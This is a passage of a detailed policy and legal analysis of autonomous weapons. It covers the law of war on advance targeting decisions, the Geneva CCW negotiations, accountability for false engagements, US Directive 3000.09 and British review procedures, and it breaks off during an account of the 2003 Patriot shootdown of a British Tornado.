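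On this view, the law can allow a decision to be made in advance. But while a pilot who bombs a bridge has to judge one strike, someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in the area where it operates and at any time while it runs, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC concludes that nobody can do this without strict limits on the weapon and the surroundings it is used in.

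### A missile at sea and a truck in a town

Suppose a captain in wartime switches on a ship's gun in an empty stretch of ocean. An anti-ship missile is a military objective and will still be one when it arrives. Nobody is aboard it, stopping it protects the ship whenever it comes, and the debris falls into the water. The captain can judge whether firing meets the rules of distinction and proportionality before the enemy launches anything, provided the gun recognises missiles reliably and no civilian ship or aircraft comes near.

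The ICRC contrasts such targets with a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective only while the army is using it. A hypothetical example of one truck over a single morning shows how quickly its legal status can change.

| Time | What the truck is doing | Would an attack be lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Carrying soldiers along an empty road | Yes |
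| 07:30 | Carrying soldiers through a crowded market | The truck is a military objective, but the harm to shoppers would probably be excessive |
| 09:00 | Delivering bread for its owner | No, it is a civilian object |
| 11:00 | Standing empty outside the bakery | Only if the army is about to use it again and destroying it now would bring a definite advantage |

If the soldiers sit under a canvas cover, a drone's camera might record the same truck four times. Better sensors could detect the crowd in the market or the soldiers climbing aboard. The 11:00 case is harder because the answer depends on what the enemy intends.

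### Targets that stay military

An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by nature. A hill may qualify by its location, a hotel by its use as a barracks, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it.

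The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because these are likely to keep their status between activation and strike. They are also easier to recognise. A weapon that listens for a particular type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks carrying soldiers may attack families fleeing in similar trucks. The restriction would require little change from armed forces at present. They generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025).

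Additional Protocol I requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is still civilian. This can rule out a firing threshold that a commander has set only by weighing the harm of missing a threat against the harm of a false engagement. If missing a threat would be three times as bad, the commander would fire at anything more than 25% likely to be hostile. Among trucks in a town, that could mean attacking nearly three civilian trucks for every military one, and a lawyer would struggle to describe this as directing attacks at military objectives.

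People are harder to classify than trucks, partly because their protection from attack can depend on motive, which no sensor can measure. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy loses that protection during the theft, but one who steals them for money does not. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a request to talk.

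For these reasons the ICRC also wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It warns that swarms of them could leave no survivors, since they might strike soldiers who were already wounded or surrendering. It adds that the ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed such weapons. The chance to do that may already be passing, since the maker of South Korea's Super aEgis II designed it to fire at people without an operator.

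A commander can also break the rule of distinction without hitting any civilians. The ICRC considers activating a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it to be an indiscriminate attack, and compares it to firing blind. A commander could easily do this by using recognition software in a new area without testing it there. The ICRC would prohibit any weapon whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict and explain. It is especially concerned about software that keeps learning after an attack has begun.

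### Setting a ceiling on civilian harm

Proportionality is difficult to settle early because it compares civilian harm with military advantage, and both change. The harm depends on who is near the target and on foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power. The advantage depends on how the rest of the battle is going.

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that commanders can deal with this by setting the ceiling on civilian harm conservatively. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to look for mobile missile launchers for six hours. A launcher is worth most just before it fires and less while its crew reload, so the commander sets the ceiling according to the lowest value a launcher will have in those six hours. The weapon will sometimes hold fire when an officer watching live could lawfully have attacked, but a drop in the launcher's value during the six hours will not make a strike excessive.

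This works only if the target still has military value at its least valuable moment. The truck fails that test, because destroying it at 09:00 would bring no military advantage. A ceiling of zero bystanders would not help, since the truck and its driver are civilian by then. A ceiling also depends on the machine's estimate of how many civilians are nearby. Sensors may not detect people inside a house, so a ceiling is safest to rely on in places commanders already know are empty, where they need it least.

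One judgment can sometimes cover several strikes. States including Britain, France and Germany hold that attackers should weigh the advantage expected from an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts that a force sending loitering weapons against a network of air-defence radars may consider what each strike contributes to disabling the network, but it insists that an attack must be a finite event with defined limits. If the strikes have no such connection, the commander has to justify each separately. A general permission to destroy any military vehicles that appear during a week would therefore be hard to defend as one attack.

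### The duty to call off an attack

Attackers must, as far as is feasible, stop or pause an attack once they can see that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC infers from this continuing duty that advance instructions alone are not a sufficient precaution. Of all the rules, this one most strongly supports the case for a live decision.

The duty covers only what is "feasible", which means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. When a missile is seconds from a ship, the crew can do very little beyond what they did when they set up the gun, but an army watching a truck from a drone with a working video link can look again before it fires.

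An army cannot escape the duty by choosing a weapon that is too fast to supervise. The ICRC argues that the law may require the army to use a different weapon if that weapon would let a person step in or warn civilians and using it is feasible. In many attacks the attacker chooses the speed, so this argument is a good answer to the claim that the speed of war makes human checks impossible. A timer that shuts the weapon down is useful but does not meet the duty by itself.

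### Whether the law requires a live decision

Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, wrote their article in reply to Human Rights Watch, which had called in 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not meet legal standards. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that every weapon involves people, because someone has to program its parameters and someone has to decide to use it in a particular place. They see the commander's decision to launch as an exercise of legal judgment. In their view, existing law already forbids some autonomous weapons and severely limits others, and a ban might rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than those now in use.

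In their article, they called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone past the design stage. That claim has dated badly, and Israel already had the Harpy when they made it. Their main argument does not depend on the claim.

Heyns (2013), in the UN *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, took the other side, arguing that most legal and moral codes assume that a human being will make any decision to take life. One rule he cited, from a Hague Convention, requires combatants to be "commanded by a person". This is weak support, because a weapon launched on an officer's orders has a commander. He also cited the Martens Clause, which protects people in war under "the principle of humanity". This clause fits his argument better, but states disagree about how much it prohibits by itself.

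In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the law of war requires human judgment before a killing, just as a court must have a person weigh the case before it takes someone's life or liberty. A defender of advance decisions can reply that soldiers have never had to give each enemy a hearing, and may lawfully shell a trench without knowing who is in it.

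Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti make a more careful legal argument in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016). They start from administrative law, under which an official with power over people must consider each case and may not decide it by a fixed policy that allows no exceptions. They apply this duty to armed forces, which have far greater power over the people they may kill. Programming a weapon restricts discretion in advance, so they would object to such a weapon even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

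Schmitt and Thurnher's side can reply that officials may lawfully adopt general rules as long as someone can make exceptions, and that a commander can provide for exceptions by setting the weapon to hold fire in doubtful cases. They can add that a sailor with four seconds to act has little discretion anyway. The other side answers that such a default covers only the doubts its designer foresaw, and that a shortage of time may excuse the sailor but not someone who had all day to plan a nine-hour search.

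The two sides disagree about what an armed force owes to a person in the line of fire. If it owes that person a sound decision, a careful rule made months earlier may be better than a hurried choice made on the spot. But no rule is good enough if the force owes a fresh decision about that particular person.

The disagreement hardly affects the missile at sea, which has nobody aboard, or the truck in the town, which a careful advance rule would not allow the weapon to attack. It matters most in cases such as a weapon that searches an empty desert for tanks. The tanks are military by nature and there are no civilians to harm, but a tank's crew might be trying to surrender. The treaty does not explicitly require a person to judge each target at the moment of firing, so the stricter view rests on an interpretation. The duty to call off an attack makes that interpretation reasonable wherever someone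 could feasibly be watching.

### Two phrases for human control

The British group Article 36, named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, brought the phrase *meaningful human control* into the debate in 2013. Article 36 (2024) argues that states must not permit any weapon that lacks such control. In a 2016 paper, the group wrote that this control requires predictable technology, good information for the user, timely human judgment with some chance to intervene, and a way to hold people accountable.

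Much of that work can happen before a weapon is launched. A captain who knows the gun, the waters and the likely targets exercises real control by choosing when to switch the gun on. But judgment must also be timely, which implies that it can become outdated. A commander who gave a weapon permission to hunt trucks in a town for a week would not have meaningful control in this sense, however carefully the orders were drafted.

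Diplomats in Geneva have settled on the phrase *context-appropriate human judgement and control*. The draft that Article 36 discussed in 2024 had "human involvement and judgement", and the one that Article 36 (2025) reviewed a few months later had "human control and judgement". By December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, had the present word order. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the campaigners' phrase and the diplomats' as near-equivalents, and calls for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control.

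The Geneva phrase leaves more room for advance decisions, because the context determines how much a person has to do and when. Switching on the gun may be enough in the case of the missile, while the same phrase could require someone to look at the target just before the strike in the case of the truck. Two governments could therefore agree on the phrase but disagree about what it requires for nearly every weapon.

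Türkiye has already put a permissive reading of the draft on record. According to an automatic UN transcript of the expert group's meeting on 4 September 2026, its delegate said the draft allowed autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised earlier, which describes a pre-authorised decision almost exactly. The delegate added that the references to judgment and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The point about constant control is hard to dispute, since few governments would call it unlawful to let a ship's gun fire at missiles automatically. But the delegate did not explain how old an authorisation may be, or how much circumstances can change before it lapses.

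### The Geneva talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the rules on scattered mines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The expert group worked from 2024 to 2026 under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and UN records show that it adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026.

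Before the adoption, in den Bosch explained how the group understood its working description of an autonomous weapon. The description covers a weapon that chooses for itself among objects of a certain class, but not one that attacks a specific group of targets picked by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a formation they have identified. A swarm would be covered if sent to look for enemy tanks in general, but not if sent against one particular tank formation. The explanation leaves open whether the swarm would be covered once that formation scatters.

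Delegates also argued about timing. One, whom the UN transcript does not name, objected to wording that would have tied a person's choice of target to the moment of engagement. The delegate said that what matters is who determines the target, and that when the people behind an attack have chosen a specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human".

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft as a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it would require tests in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC objected that the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people and had dropped an earlier provision restricting autonomous weapons to attacking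 objects that are military by nature. Without that provision, attackers could still target the truck in the town if they believed they could meet the general rules.

In a separate advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) supports a two-tier approach that would prohibit the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A treaty of that kind would probably leave guns such as the Phalanx in service.

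The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the parties agreed at a review conference in November 2026 to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument". Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". A News adds that the expert group will make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The parties have not yet decided whether it will have any legal force.

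Most states wanted a binding agreement. In October, 163 of them had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. The United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant to accept binding limits, and Türkiye had told the expert group that its work should not become a step towards a treaty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", Human Rights Watch called it disappointing, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

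A majority of the parties, 65 or more, can also get around the consensus rule by calling a negotiating conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out before the review conference. Such a conference could write a treaty without American or Russian consent, but it could not make either country join. Commanders in those countries will have to work from existing law for at least the next two years, and probably longer.

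### Who answers for a false engagement

If a ship's gun shoots down an airliner, the state that the ship belongs to is responsible for any violation of the law, whichever member of its armed forces made the mistake. The state may also pay compensation without admitting a violation. After USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but did not accept legal liability, and nobody was prosecuted.

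Individual guilt is harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have also accepted recklessness. An officer who makes an honest mistake has not committed a war crime, even if it kills hundreds of people. Commanders can be held criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but this rule doesn't fit a machine, because a machine cannot commit a crime. A country's military law can also punish negligence, but a court applying it would need to know which part of the decision went wrong.

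| What went wrong | Who decided it | When that person may be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covered airliners as well as missiles | The designer | The designer knew this, or should have, and warned nobody |
| The gun misread an aircraft in conditions nobody had tested | The tester | The report hid the gap in the tests |
| The gun was in automatic mode beneath an air route | The commander | The commander had the flight schedules, or could easily have got them |
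| The gun was still on after the permission ran out | The operator | The operator knew the time limit and could have switched the gun off |

Several of these failures may occur together, and each may be small. The designer might have assumed that crews would stay away from air routes, while the commander assumed that the gun could recognise an airliner. If both assumptions were reasonable, a court might convict neither. In den Bosch told Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, that some states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability. Mistakes made entirely by people can leave the same gap, as in the Vincennes case. Deciding in advance makes the gap more likely, because it spreads the choice among people who may never have met.

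Campaigners and some governments see human control as the solution. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control, and welcomes measures to help users understand how their systems work. In another UN transcript, a delegate says control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. They are right that it is unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. But putting a person at the console does not solve the problem if that person has no time to act. Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system that other people designed.

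Records would help an investigator only if they cover people as well as software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for AI agents in general, most of them in business. It points out that current technical systems can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that permission. After a false engagement, a weapon's log should therefore let investigators identify by name who wrote the rule, who vouched for the tests, and who decided that the gun could be on in that place at that hour.

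## Getting the system approved

Even when a rule is lawful and has sensible limits, someone must approve the weapon that will carry it out. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out the procedure. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the latest public version is from 2023. The directive requires every design to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban any type of weapon. Developers of some autonomous weapons must also get the agreement of three senior officials at two separate points.

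The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this standard covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a person to control it by hand. People can therefore meet the standard through decisions they make in advance.

### How the directive classes a weapon

A weapon's class depends mainly on who selects the target.

| Class | Who selects the target | Example |
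|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator picks a target or a specific group, and the weapon finds and hits it | A homing torpedo fired at a chosen ship |
| Autonomous, supervised | The weapon, while an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable | The Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon, and nobody can step in | The Harpy |

The directive classifies a weapon by its intended use as well as its technology. For example, it counts a missile that finds its target only after launch as semi-autonomous if pilots are trained to use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets.

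A weapon meant to operate both with and without a person choosing its targets counts as autonomous, so a company cannot avoid review by adding a mode in which a person chooses. But a drone that could select its own targets, such as the Altius, can count as semi-autonomous if its owners intend an operator to approve every attack. A commander who later wants to let it select targets on its own needs specific approval, unless the new use is exempt.

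Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. If operators send a swarm against a formation that then scatters, it is unclear which class the swarm is in when it attacks.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines. Other rules cover mines, but their omission is striking because a mine can explode decades after someone authorized its use.

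### What the senior officials must see

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the one before *fielding*, or putting the weapon into operational use. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises these officials.

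| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that they can, with the real controls, training and tactics |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish within the intended limits, or else stop or ask an operator | Not listed again |
| Bystanders | The design and the plan for using it account for risks to anything that is not a target | Not listed again |
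| Failures | The design makes them unlikely and limits the harm | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have covered those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

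A review before development makes sense because some faults are expensive to fix later. For example, a weapon built without a data link cannot send an operator a request for help. The later list oddly omits time, area and bystanders, even though a prototype may not behave as its designers planned. But the directive's general policy requires tests to show that a weapon stays within its limits, so careful reviewers would check all three again.

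The directive does not say how many mistakes are acceptable. It requires the standard of testing to match the possible consequences of an "unintended engagement", which includes false engagements and unacceptable harm to bystanders. It adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". The reviewers have to settle this trade-off behind the firing threshold themselves, and the public cannot see what they choose.

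There is little evidence of how well the reviews work. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. By 2023 the Pentagon would no longer comment on specific weapons. Scharre told the publication that the 2012 directive had not explained how to start a review or whom to ask. The 2023 version added a flow chart and the working group, which made it easier to seek approval. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint".

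The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent laws require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver and to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress may therefore learn much more than the public about how often officials conduct or waive these reviews.

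### Weapons that skip the senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons and three kinds of autonomous weapon need no senior review. The most important of the three is a supervised weapon that defends a base, ship or vehicle with people in it. The developers still need the ordinary approvals, tests and legal review, and they must document before development and again before fielding why the exemption applies.

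The conditions for this exemption closely match those that make an advance decision sound.

| Condition | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| An operator supervises the weapon | Someone may be able to prevent a second mistake |
| It attacks equipment, not people | An incoming missile cannot surrender, and its military status does not change on the way |
| It defends the place locally | The crew can learn what normally moves through a small area |
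| The attack is sudden, or large enough to overwhelm the defenders | A live decision would come too late to be worth much |
| People are inside the place it defends | Missing a threat could cost lives, which justifies firing on weaker evidence |

The Phalanx meets all five conditions when it defends its own ship against missiles. But the conditions do not cover whether the machine will recognise the situation, which only tests can show. Patriot batteries are also exempt when crews use them this way, and they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The term "equipment" also includes aircraft with people aboard. The exemption is still a good guide to whether people can make the judgment in advance.

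In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels. This exemption is harder to justify because it does not require the attack to be sudden or the defence to be local. Losing a robot is also less serious than losing a crew, so the weapon should need stronger evidence before it fires. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". He gave the example of a robot dog with an automatic cannon that wanders near enemy tanks. Without any senior official having approved the weapon, it could attack the tanks in self-defence, even though tanks usually have people inside.

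The 2023 version also allows networked defence, in which the weapon is located away from the base it protects. The directive still requires an operator who can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. Breaking Defense took the change to mean that the weapon could keep firing after its remote supervisor lost contact, which is more than the directive allows.

The remaining exemption covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by disrupting its electronics. Mistakes with these weapons are less likely to kill anyone.

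### When a weapon needs a new review

An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. A modified weapon needs both senior reviews again if any of these differs substantially from before:

- its algorithms
- its missions
- the places where it will operate
- its targets
- the countermeasures that its users expect from an enemy

The list is sensible. In the radar experiments, for instance, new surroundings alone ruined the recognition scores. But the directive does not define "substantially", and developers who want to avoid months of review have a reason to describe a change as small.

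The triggers also apply to modified versions of a weapon. If an enemy learns to fool an unmodified weapon, the directive relies on the armed services to monitor the weapon and notice that it needs more tests. The Pentagon's testing office is supposed to help, but it has lost much of its staff.

An October 2026 GAO report gives some reason to doubt that the monitoring will happen. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

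Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the fielding review requires a monitoring system to be in place, and an official who knows of no plan for one is not close to meeting that requirement.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. Previously, Pentagon rules required officials to reissue, update or cancel a directive only once every ten years.

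The memorandum gives few instructions about the new text. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions. Few of the recognition systems in published tests would meet a strict version of that standard. The memorandum does not mention the senior reviews or the exemptions, so the update could tighten, loosen or keep them.

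By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published a revised directive. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. By law, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days, but the committees need not tell the public. The 2023 text is still the best available guide to the procedure, though it may no longer be in force.

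The memorandum also bears on a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the company's restrictions on using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use the model for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not make military decisions. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. NSPM-11 later required agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that US forces depend on. It also required them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of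 AI* (2026), interprets the contract requirement as covering companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Directive 3000.09 does not address whether a supplier may set its own limits.

### Software that selects the targets

The update has also prompted disagreement about what the directive should cover. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, while the important choices are moving into the software that commands it. Such software can combine sensor data, assign targets to hundreds of drones and determine when they strike. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or directs munitions from elsewhere.

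Suppose each drone in a swarm attacks only the vehicle that a central program assigns to it. Someone who reviewed only the drone might class it as semi-autonomous because it follows instructions, even though no person chose the vehicle. That review would miss the most important decision, which the central program makes.

Tan, writing for Just Security, thinks the directive needs clearer definitions but no overhaul. Tan wants the Pentagon to explain how narrow a "specific target group" must be and where AI agents that plan or carry out military actions fit in the directive.

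The two proposals are closer than they seem. The directive already defines an operator as a person, so a drone whose targets come from software does not meet the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive also uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system," which includes a weapon's related equipment. A short statement that related equipment includes targeting software would achieve most of what Bondar and Mande want without a new definition.

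In one passage they go further and would include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could cover a program that only recommends targets, or even one that sorts intelligence reports, and three senior officials could not review all such software carefully. A better test is whether a person actually selects the target. Software supports a decision when an officer has time to examine a recommendation and reject it, but if the officer approves hundreds an hour, the software is in effect selecting the targets and reviewers should treat it as doing so.

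### The British procedure

Britain's Ministry of Defence applies a policy on human involvement, a legal review of new weapons and a set of rules for military AI. Britain has no separate senior review for a defined class of autonomous weapons.

The ministry's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepts either live supervision or setting the system's operating parameters as such involvement. British policy therefore explicitly allows pre-authorised decisions, while the American directive leaves room for them by not defining the appropriate level of human judgment.

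Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), another ministry document, explains that military lawyers do these checks and advise at several stages of a purchase. As in the American procedure, they can raise a problem while engineers can still change the design.

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) sets the rules for AI. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. It covers all kinds of AI, including software that only gives advice, so it applies to some of the targeting tools that concern Bondar and Mande.

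The two countries could therefore treat the same weapon differently. The American system classes an older gun that fires by fixed rules as an autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets. The British AI rules may not cover the gun if its software does not count as AI, though it would still need British safety and legal reviews. The American approach is better at covering simple machines that can kill by themselves, while the British approach is better suited to complex software that influences people who use lethal force.

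### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

A slow approval can also lead to deaths if it leaves a base undefended. In his counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026, Hegseth tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Many of the weapons it covers would probably not need the senior review, because they operate under human supervision to defend occupied bases against unmanned aircraft. Their main safeguard would then be the ordinary checks, which the memorandum speeds up.

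It limits repeat safety reviews and generally allows ten days for legal reviews. According to ExecutiveGov, it also requires officials to reuse documentation when another service or agency has already cleared a component, a use or a test result, so that commanders facing the same threat get approval faster. This avoids waste, but bases that face the same threat may have very different surroundings. A gun that performed well in an empty desert would detect far more harmless aircraft beside an airport, so more of its alarms would be false.

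Whoever approves the system can directly compare the harm from waiting with the harm that more tests would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drones do an average of 5 units of damage for every month a base lacks a new gun. Two more months of testing would allow 10 units of damage. If the tests cut the chance of a false engagement in the gun's first year from 4% to 1%, and a false engagement does 300 units of damage, they prevent an average of 9 units, and the base should field the gun now. Beside an airport, where a false engagement might do 1,000 units of damage, the same tests would prevent an average of 30, and the base should wait.

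An interim approval can avoid this choice. Under the memorandum, officials should grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The base beside the airport could use its gun at once, provided an operator approves every shot, and leave the automatic mode off until the tests are complete. This is sound only if the operator's approval remains a requirement until someone has reviewed the new evidence.

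The memorandum puts more pressure on officials who refuse than on those who approve. A refusal needs a signed explanation, and the requester must alert Hegseth's office if an authority fails to act within 30 days. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a version dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". These records go to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. A month earlier, its spokesperson had said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

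Setting deadlines and naming the person responsible for each request is a reasonable way to deal with requests that sit unanswered for months. But an official who doubts a weapon now has to defend those doubts to the organisation responsible for getting it into use. A written record of the evidence behind each approval would mean that officials who approve a weapon also have to justify their decision, and it would help investigators if the weapon later hit the wrong aircraft.

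The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, including the federal law on when the military may act against drones at certain sites in the United States. A base commander might therefore receive an approved gun within weeks but have no authority to fire it at a particular drone.

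## Supervising the system and withdrawing permission

Once a base has an approved gun and the authority to use it, someone has to watch it while it runs. Directive 3000.09 exempts many defensive weapons from senior review partly because an operator supervises them, so it matters what that operator can do. According to the ICRC, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a switch or a working data link.

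### How much time a supervisor has

Suppose a missile flies at 1,000 metres a second and the radar first detects it 25 kilometres away. It will arrive in 25 seconds. If the defence needs 10 of those seconds to track the missile and shoot it down, a person has 15 seconds to decide. If five missiles arrive together and one person has to judge them all, that leaves three seconds each. In general,

time per target = (distance ÷ speed − time the defence needs) ÷ number of targets

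| Attack | Time to arrival | Time per target for a person |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at 1,000 m/s, detected at 25 km | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Five such missiles together | 25 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Five missiles at 300 m/s, detected at 25 km | 83 seconds | about 15 seconds |
| One aircraft at 200 m/s, detected at 100 km | 500 seconds | about 8 minutes |

In three seconds, a person can read a label on a screen and press a button, but cannot call a pilot or look up a flight plan. The supervisor therefore has only the information the machine has already used. In an attack like this, the captain exercises real control earlier, when deciding to enable the automatic mode, and in effect decides then about all five missiles.

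Extra time helps only if the supervisor can tell apart the tracks that the machine confuses, because a veto will sometimes stop a correct shot. Suppose a machine is about to fire at 100 tracks, of which 90 are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. As in the earlier example, a false engagement counts as a loss of 300 and a missed threat as a loss of 100.

| Supervisor | Friendly aircraft spared | Missiles let through | Net benefit |
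|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoes one track in ten at random | 1 | 9 | −600 |
| Knows the flight plans, and vetoes 80% of the aircraft and 5% of the missiles | 8 | 4.5 | +1,950 |

In these invented figures, a supervisor who always agrees with the machine adds nothing, and one who guesses makes the defence worse.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, although people were supervising them both times. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many more friendly flights than missiles,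 even very rare errors were likely to hit a friendly aircraft.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls one of the manufacturer's engineers telling him that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Missing a warhead would have been catastrophic, and there were no friendly aircraft at that height to hit. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had needed it to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles.

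#### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at the battery. The crew's equipment sent the track an identification request and received no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

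The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found that several safeguards had failed.

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The classification rule | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met them |
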